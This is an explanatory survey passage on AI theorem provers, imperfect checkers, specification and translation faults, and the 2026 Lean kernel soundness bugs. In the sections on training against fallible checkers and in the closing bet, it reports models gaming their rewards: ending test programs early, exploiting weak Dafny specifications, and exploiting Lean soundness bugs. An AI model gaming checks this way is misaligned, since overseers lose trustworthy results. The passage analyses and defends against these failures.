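The table compares the two approaches on miniF2F-test. Kimina-Prover-RL writes whole proofs and is the same size as Reaper-1. *OProver* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also writes whole proofs, but revises each failed attempt using Lean's error messages and similar proofs from a library.

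| System | Approach | Parameters | Attempts per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Tree search | 3 billion | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% |
| Reaper-1 | Tree search | 1.7 billion, plus retriever | 32 searches of up to 8,192 passes | 79.9% |
| Kimina-Prover-RL | Whole proofs | 1.7 billion | 32 proofs | 76.6% |
| Pythagoras-Prover | Whole proofs | 4 billion | 32 proofs | 86.1% |
| Pythagoras-Prover | Whole proofs | 32 billion | 2,048 proofs | 93.0% |
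| OProver | Whole proofs, revised | 32 billion | 32 attempts of several rounds | 93.3% |

These figures don't show which approach is better. Thirty-two searches with Reap can take up to 262,144 passes through a tree, while 32 attempts with Pythagoras-Prover produce 32 proofs, each with up to 30,000 tokens of reasoning and code. AlphaProof and Pythagoras-Prover also used corrected versions of the benchmark, which replace some faulty statements. Wang and colleagues say that their own comparison doesn't give each system the same amount of computing.

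Reaper-1 and Kimina-Prover-RL are the closest in size, and Reaper-1, which uses tree search, leads by 3.3 points. That lead is smaller than the four points Reap lost when its retriever was replaced by the better of the two hand-written rules. But Pythagoras-Prover beats Reaper-1 without a retriever, using a model a little over twice the size. On Putnam problems, the best published results come from systems whose computing budgets are very large or unknown. The closed system Seed-Prover, which writes and revises whole proofs, solved 331 of them, but Leang and colleagues note that nobody outside the company knows how much computing it used.

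Each approach has a plausible advantage. Tree search runs every tactic as it goes, so one bad step doesn't ruin the steps before it. A whole-proof model can plan the argument before writing any code, but a single error makes the proof fail. The difference is shrinking. Reaper-1's tactics have become small programs that state a lemma and prove it in one step, and OProver's revisions let it keep the sound parts of a failed proof.

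The evidence on revision is mixed. Without it, OProver's result on miniF2F-test fell from 93.3 to 88.4 percent, but that version also did less work per attempt. In a fairer test that fixed the total number of proofs, revising each attempt up to 16 times worked best on four of five benchmarks at all but small budgets. On the Putnam problems, which were the hardest, OProver solved 11.3 percent with eight rounds of revision and 10.7 percent with 16, because longer revision left fewer fresh starts. Leang and colleagues also tested fresh starts on Putnam problems. At about the same estimated cost, their model solved 88 problems using fresh starts, and a rival model that revised its proofs solved 86. They suggest that a revised proof often inherits an early mistake. But the models differed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of revision.

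AI-generated research results can now also come with formal proofs. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, together with a Lean version. Subhash Khot posed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that choosing a value for one fixes the value of the other. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some assignment satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles where no assignment satisfies more than a tiny fraction of them.

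The result settles how well programs can approximate many optimization problems. One example is dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8 percent of the maximum, and guaranteeing any higher percentage is now known to be NP-hard. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

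### Steps the model never proposes

The search stays sound when a language model supplies the candidate steps, but it is no longer complete. It cannot prove a theorem if every proof needs a step that the model never generates.

Sampling is likely to miss a necessary step on a long proof. Suppose the search samples three options at each node, and each sample has a 0.5 probability of being the necessary one. The necessary option then appears among the three with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. If there is only one proof and it has ten such steps, all ten appear in the tree only 26 percent of the time. If the probability per sample is 0.1, the figure is about two in a million. When a step is missing, changing the search order can't help, because the tree doesn't contain the proof.

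Reap and AlphaProof reduce the problem by sampling more tactics at states they visit often. With Reap's settings, the model writes six tactics when it first evaluates a state, six more after about 150 visits, and another six after about 470. Even the root of a full search with 8,192 passes gets at most about 72 samples, including duplicates and tactics that fail. Starting a new search also gives the model another chance to write the missing step.

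Neither remedy helps if the sampling rule gives a step zero probability. In Pendurkar and Sharon's experiments, the language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) from the 50 most probable, so a step that needs any other token can never appear, however long the search runs.

In principle, a program could easily restore completeness by spending half its time trying every possible string of text as a proof, in order of length. It would eventually find any proof that exists, but this guarantee would have no practical value because 95 printable characters give about 4 × 10^39 strings of length 20.

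Pendurkar and Sharon worked out how much of the Levin bound still holds in this setting. Their policy is the language model itself, which gives each passage a probability, so the search needs no extra queries to judge partial answers. At each node, the search samples up to three passages and removes duplicates. The original proof fails for the full tree because sampling may leave out the best path, but it still works for the sampled tree. The number of expansions before the search reaches a finished response is at most the lowest ratio of depth to path probability among the finished responses in that tree. Each expansion generates at most three passages, so the number of passages generated is at most three times that bound.

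This bound covers any finished response, right or wrong. Suppose the sampled tree contains a wrong response at depth 4 with probability 0.4 and a correct one at depth 5 with probability 0.1. Their values are 10 and 50. The search reaches the wrong response within 10 expansions and returns it. If a checker rejected that response and the search continued, it would reach the correct one within 50 expansions, by the same argument.

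Pendurkar and Sharon leave out that check because they assume that most real tasks don't have an exact checker. They compare Levin tree search with a guided depth-first search on three tasks: rearranging stacks of blocks, sorting five numbers by swaps, and answering questions by logical deduction. The table shows the share of correct responses with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

| Task | Levin tree search | Depth-first search |
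|---|---|---|
| Blocks, 2 steps | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Blocks, 4 steps | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| Blocks, 8 steps | 10.6% | 4.6% |
| Blocks, 12 steps | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Sorting | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Logical deduction | 70.4% | 49.0% |

Levin tree search did at least as well as depth-first search in every comparison in this test, across four models. Depth-first search often continued from a poor first passage until the response was complete. It also used extra queries to judge partial answers on the block and deduction tasks. The budgets were just large enough for depth-first search to finish a response to every problem, so all its failures were wrong answers. On the four-step block problems, 81 percent of its responses were wrong.

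### Language models with plan checkers

For the block problems, a program can check a proposed plan exactly by carrying it out move by move and testing whether it reaches the goal. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued for making such a program part of the planning process. They held that language models can't reliably make plans or check their own, but are good at suggesting candidates. In an LLM-Modulo system, the model writes a plan, a set of critics tests it, and the system adds their objections to the next prompt. Some critics are exact, while others, which may themselves be language models, judge matters such as style.

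GPT-4 alone solved about a third of the block problems. With an exact checker and up to 15 rounds of feedback, it solved 82 percent. On a version with misleading names for the actions, it reached only about 10 percent. The names change neither the underlying problem nor the test for a correct plan, so the drop comes from the guide, which proposes fewer plans that work.

It is less clear how much the content of the feedback matters. Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Kambhampati found that GPT-4 did worse when it criticized its own answers, because it often rejected correct ones. An exact checker improved the results, but most of the gain remained when the program prompted GPT-4 again after each rejection without explaining the error. In those experiments, the checker helped mainly by determining when to stop. OProver's results suggest that detailed error messages can help more once a model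 has trained on them.

Later results have weakened the claim that language models can't plan. Later in 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. It solved 97.8 percent of 600 block problems and 52.8 percent of the renamed ones. In 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, the hand-designed planner from the Sokoban comparison. Renaming still lowered the language models' scores, though by less than it had for earlier models.

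A checker is useful even when the model is strong. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview block problems that have no solution, and for more than half of them it returned a full plan, which an exact checker would reject.

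## How faults in the checker or the specification reach the answer

With a perfect checker, a bad guide only wastes time. If the checker sometimes accepts a wrong answer, a bad guide also makes the system's answers less reliable, because it sends the checker more wrong candidates.

### The chance that an accepted answer is right

Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, and let e be the share of wrong candidates that the checker accepts. Suppose the checker accepts every correct candidate. Out of N candidates, it then accepts pN correct ones and (1 − p)eN wrong ones, so the chance that an accepted answer is right is

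p / (p + (1 − p)e)

With e = 0.001, the checker accepts one wrong answer in every 1,000. If one candidate in 100 is correct, a million candidates include 10,000 correct ones and 990,000 wrong ones. The checker accepts all the correct ones and 990 of the wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 91 percent of the time. If only one candidate in 10,000 is correct, the same checker accepts 100 correct answers and about 1,000 wrong ones out of a million, so an accepted answer is right 9 percent of the time.

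When e is zero, the formula gives 1 for any p above zero, so the guide doesn't affect the result. Otherwise, the result depends on p, which depends on the guide and the difficulty of the problem. If p falls by a factor of 100, e has to fall by about the same factor to keep the answers equally reliable.

In the list puzzle, a small fault in the checker could make most of the accepted programs wrong. A checker that ignored the order of the numbers would accept 132 of the 10,000 programs, of which only 12 work. It would still reject 98.8 percent of the wrong programs, but an accepted program picked at random would have only a 1 in 11 chance of being right. The result would also depend on the guide, since one that always sorted before reversing could find a correct program first.

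Longer searches also expose a weak checker when they are run across a set of problems. On any one problem, if every candidate has the same chance of being correct, the first accepted answer is equally reliable however many rejections came before it. Suppose 100 easy problems have p = 0.1, 100 hard ones have p = 0.0001, and e is again 0.001. The table shows the expected results if the search stops at the first accepted answer or at a fixed limit.

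| Limit per problem | Answers returned | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 candidates | 67 | 65 | 2 |
| 1,000 candidates | 167 | 105 | 62 |

Raising the limit on attempts adds 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones. The search solves most of the easy problems early, so most of the extra attempts go to hard problems, where nearly all the answers the checker accepts are wrong.

### Programs that pass their tests

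Tests are the most common imperfect checker for programs. They cover only a few inputs, so a wrong program passes if it behaves correctly on those. DeepCoder uses five examples per program, so it can also accept a wrong program that fits all five.

Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied the effect on repeated sampling in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024). For each exercise in two standard sets, they had language models write short Python programs until one passed the ordinary tests. They then ran the accepted programs on much larger sets of tests. Programs from weaker models failed the larger tests more often, as the formula predicts when p is low. A weak model with unlimited attempts therefore couldn't match the accuracy of a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. When they also counted a penalty for each wrong answer, the best number of attempts was often below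 ten. The effect doesn't depend on the particular models they tested, which are now old.

Larger programming tasks have the same problem. SWE-bench asks AI agents to fix real faults in open-source Python projects, and it accepts a fix if it passes a selection of the project's tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu ran the developers' full test suites and found that 7.8 percent of the accepted fixes failed them. They also generated tests to compare each accepted fix with the developers' own, and about 30 percent behaved differently. They inspected a sample of these by hand and judged 28.6 percent of the sample certainly wrong. Together, these errors had raised the reported success rates by about six percentage points.

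*UTBoost* (2025), by Boxi Yu and colleagues, used a language model to write more tests for the same benchmark. The new tests exposed 345 wrong fixes that the original tests had accepted. Correcting the scores changed 18 ranking positions on one version of the benchmark and 11 on another. Extra tests lower e but can't show that it is zero.

### Training against a checker that can be fooled

The value of e is the share of a guide's wrong candidates that the checker accepts, so it depends on the guide as well as the checker. Training can raise e if it rewards every accepted answer, because the guide then learns to produce whatever the checker accepts, right or wrong.

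Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers are right (p = 0.01), and the checker accepts every right answer and 0.1 percent of wrong ones (e = 0.001). The checker then accepts 1.1 percent of all answers, and 91 percent of those are right. Training raises p to 0.05, but the model also learns a trick that gets half its wrong answers accepted. The acceptance rate rises to 52.5 percent, which looks like progress, but the share of accepted answers that are right falls below 10 percent.

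In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model being trained on programming tasks learned to end the test program early, so that it received the reward without passing all the tests.

Even with a formal verifier, the specification can be too weak. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained language models to write programs in Dafny, a language in which the programmer specifies what each function must achieve and a verifier tries to prove that the code does so. The first round of training raised the share of the reward that the model earned from 2.2 to 58.1 percent. Tan then found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. For example, if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order,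 the verifier would correctly accept a function that always returns an empty list.

Tan removed the tasks with incomplete or exploitable specifications and trained a model that could revise its work after reading the verifier's messages. Its success rate rose from 9.7 to 31.1 percent. Because the tasks and the training method both changed, the gap between this result and the first result of 58.1 percent doesn't measure how much of the first came from exploiting specifications.

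Proof assistants have had similar incidents. The discussion *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, which Rute (2025) began, lists some of them. In April 2025, a reader noticed that some proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model for writing Lean proofs, were invalid. They relied on a bug in an old version of Lean that could leave a gap in a proof without a warning. The bug was outside the kernel, and Lean's command for listing a proof's assumptions would have revealed the gap.

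### Statements that change in translation

Mathematicians usually write problems in ordinary language, so a person or model must translate them before Lean can check a proof. The translation can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A problem that asks for every natural number n with n − 5 = 0 therefore has six answers, 0 to 5, unless the translator chooses a different kind of number.

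Translation errors are also more common among the statements a prover proves than among all translated statements, because some errors make a theorem trivial, for example by giving it contradictory assumptions. Suppose 90 percent of translations are faithful, and a prover can prove 5 percent of the faithful statements and 50 percent of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 statements, it will prove 45 faithful ones and 50 faulty ones. More than half of its proofs will be of the wrong theorem, even though Lean has checked every one correctly.

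Measured error rates vary with the material and the standard of comparison. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu et al., 2022) reports that a language model translated 25.3 percent of a set of competition problems perfectly into Isabelle. Models have improved a great deal since then. *ReForm* (Chen et al., 2025) reports that human experts also make errors of meaning, in up to 38.5 percent of the formal statements it examined.

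*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), by Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh, examined the benchmark behind many of the results for theorem provers and found that the formal and informal versions of more than half its problems differed. Ospanov and colleagues then tested whole systems, which had to read a problem in ordinary language, translate it and prove it. The best system succeeded on about 36 percent of the problems. Earlier work had reported 97 percent accuracy for translation and 69 percent for proof, which multiplied together would suggest a success rate of about 67 percent. After they corrected the benchmark, the best result rose to 70 percent, so faults in the benchmark's statements had caused much of the shortfall.

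Verified software depends on specifications in the same way. Symbolic Software (2026) alleged that a cryptography library had contained a wrong formal specification since August 2024. The library implements ML-KEM, a standard method for exchanging encryption keys. According to the company, the verification tools missed the mismatch between the specification and the code because the developers had set them to assume the relevant proof, although the project's status page listed that part as verified. The developers have published a response to the company's criticism, so this account is only one side of a dispute. Readers of such a status page still need to know which proofs the tools checked and which they assumed.

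### A compression library with a proof

In April 2026, testing found faults in a program with a Lean proof of correctness. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a new version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved that it worked. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data.

This theorem covers only files that the library compressed, but an attacker can supply any file. The theorem would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that left the data unchanged, though the library has other proofs about the parts of its compression method.

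Kiran Gopinathan's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) describes using the AI model Claude to look for faults in a library containing code verified in Lean. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the model gave up when it learned that the code was verified. Claude then set up 16 fuzzers, programs that run software on huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. They ran the library more than 105 million times in about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two faults elsewhere.

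One fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. No proof was wrong, because nobody had written a specification or any theorems for this part. The code used the size given in the archive's index without checking it, so the program would crash if a 156-byte file listed several exabytes of data and it tried to reserve that much memory. The standard unzip program first compares the listed size with the size of the actual file.

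The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. Because of a mistake in a size calculation, the runtime could reserve too little memory and then write beyond the end of it. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that date. The proofs were based on the assumption that the runtime worked correctly, so they could not reveal the fault.

Gopinathan compares the result with tests of CompCert, a C compiler with verified parts, in which researchers found bugs in the unverified parts but none in the verified optimization steps. In both cases, the proofs seem to have prevented bugs in the code they applied to. The 105 million runs alone could not have shown this, because they covered only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

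### Lean's kernel bugs in 2026

A fault in a proof assistant's kernel can affect proofs in every subject the software covers. In Lean's logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so someone who gets the kernel to accept one can prove any statement.

The Lean project fixed one such bug on 22 July 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, who found it with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one.

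Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did an outdated version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained what happened in a postmortem that skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length. The kernel and nanoda were each missing a check in a different place, and the disproof relied on both omissions. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it about a week before the kernel bug became known.

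On 28 July, Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small example and reported the kernel bug. The Lean project pushed a fix an hour later and released it that day, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records. Kumar believes the two bugs came to light so close together by coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

More fixes followed. The table lists the faults that the project's release notes call definite soundness problems. Comparator is the project's tool for checking untrusted proofs.

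| Release | Faults | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Lean 4.32.1, 22 July | One in the kernel | Did not affect comparator |
| Lean 4.32.2, 28 July | One in the kernel, behind the Collatz "disproof" | Affected comparator; current nanoda catches it |
| Lean 4.33.0, 10 August | Three more | One affected comparator when used without an external checker |
| Lean 4.34.0, 14 September | Two in the kernel and one in the runtime | nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of the kernel faults |

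That makes eight faults in under eight weeks. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) also lists several changes that add protection without fixing a known soundness bug. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three September faults after using the company's internal models to search for them. The repairs included extra checks on definitions that the kernel generates for itself. Lean also began to require a newer version of the library it uses for large-number arithmetic, because bugs in older versions could lead to unsound results.

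A fault outside the kernel can also make an invalid proof look valid. On 9 September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean's editor displaying its usual blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The company had found the fault, in a text-handling function, while using GPT-5.6 to experiment with code review. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the patch was already in the test version of the next release.

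### Comparing the proof with a trusted statement

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs. For everyday work by honest authors, the editor's check marks are enough. A stricter check lists every assumption behind a theorem, which exposes unfinished proofs and added axioms. The guidance treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends the tool comparator for them.

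Comparator starts with a file in which a trusted person has written the theorem but left out the proof. It then does the following:

1. It builds the submitted solution in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the submission's code can do to the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the proof as plain data and does the remaining checks outside the sandbox.
3. It confirms that the theorem, including every definition it depends on, matches the trusted file.
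4. It runs the proof through one or more kernels and rejects any assumptions that the user hasn't permitted.

Comparing the definitions matters because a submission could keep the wording of a theorem but change what one of its symbols means. Reap's final replay similarly checks the original theorem, but comparator is also designed to guard against authors who try to cheat.

As with the proof of VP ≠ VNP, people still have to confirm that the trusted statement and its definitions mean what they should. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it can be hard. Tan notes that when mathematicians formalized a theorem of Peter Scholze's in Lean, a team of experts took a month to translate the statement of one key intermediate theorem.

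Many people can check the formal statement of a famous conjecture before anyone claims a proof. In Rute's discussion, Elliot Glazer says Lean's statement of the Riemann hypothesis has already had thorough scrutiny. Timothy Chow points out that an ordinary lemma in a new paper is much harder to check, since the average referee may not be able to tell whether the Lean version matches the text. Even well-known open problems can need many new definitions. One public collection of formal conjectures had more than 4,000 lines of supporting material that was not yet in Mathlib.

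### Independent and verified checkers

A second checker can make wrong acceptances much rarer. If two checkers each accept one wrong candidate in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both accept only one wrong candidate in a million. When one candidate in 10,000 is correct, adding the second checker raises the chance that an accepted answer is correct from 9 to 99 percent.

The Collatz case shows how that calculation can fail. Kumar's proof exploited a different bug in each checker, so the checkers' mistakes were not independent. Even so, the proof needed both bugs, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it. A second checker therefore helps, but only if users keep both up to date.

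Checkers can also share faults because one borrowed code or ideas from the other. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. De Moura's postmortem confirms that lean4lean shared the July bug. The reverse happened with one of the September faults, which nanoda shared with the official kernel but lean4lean is believed not to have had. Using several checkers with different histories therefore gives more protection than adding just one.

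The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site for testing Lean checkers, makes such comparisons easier. Its November 2026 round had 36 entries, in languages that included Rust, Haskell, COBOL and TeX, the typesetting language. The official kernel, version 4.35.0, rejected all 97 invalid proofs, while several other entries accepted at least one. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* preserves the July bug as one of these tests, so that developers will notice if a similar mistake returns. But many of the tests come from known mistakes, so a checker that passes them all may still have a mistake that nobody has thought of.

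A verified checker comes with a proof that it accepts only valid proofs, which should remove a whole class of bugs. Mario Carneiro proved parts of the lean4lean checker correct, and the work exposed a soundness bug that has since been fixed. Lean now also ships with two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, that its documentation describes as verified. In the November round, they checked all of Mathlib in 17 and 10 minutes of processor time respectively, compared with 34 for the official kernel, but they declined to process some other valid proofs.

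Even a verified checker rests on assumptions. The specification used in its correctness proof may contain a mistake, and the compiler, runtime or processor could run the checker incorrectly. The proof also depends on the soundness of Lean's logic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so verification inside Lean can't remove that assumption.

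### Will the bugs run out?

Kernel failures seem to be rare and repairable. Several of the 2026 faults, including all three from September, needed a deliberately constructed input, so people who were just proving theorems were unlikely to trigger them. The project fixed the July bug within an hour of the report. Formal proofs also remain available as data, so users can recheck old ones with a repaired kernel to see which still pass.

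However, AI models are making such inputs much easier to construct. After the Collatz case, Openwall (2026) quoted de Moura's warning that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" and that such incidents would keep happening. The eight faults in eight weeks fit this prediction, but they don't show how many remain. The same models can also find bugs for developers, as they did with the ones OpenAI reported.

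*can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between two formal-methods specialists, who give their names as Max and Thomas. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof passes comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, but its flaw takes at least 48 hours to discover. The flaw can be in the statement or in Lean itself.

Both expect models to cheat and researchers to find more soundness bugs. They disagree about whether experts would catch a false proof. Max argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean proofs, and that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that exploit their checkers. He expects these exploits to become too subtle to spot in a quick review.

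Thomas thinks experts could still expose them, because a suspicious proof is finite data they can load into a fresh copy of Lean and examine in many ways. For example, the faulty definition in the Collatz disproof causes an error if someone writes it out as ordinary source code. He admits that his analysis gives less attention to wrong statements in the trusted file, where inspecting the proof would be little help.

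The Collatz case supports Thomas's view so far, since people found the flaw within three days and reviewers could see the cheat in the proof. But a claim about a famous conjecture attracts more expert attention than most machine-written proofs do. During training, a model may submit millions of proofs that nobody reads, and each false acceptance can reinforce the behaviour that produced it. Max says it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all their Lean bugs by deliberately searching for them or came across some while trying to earn rewards.
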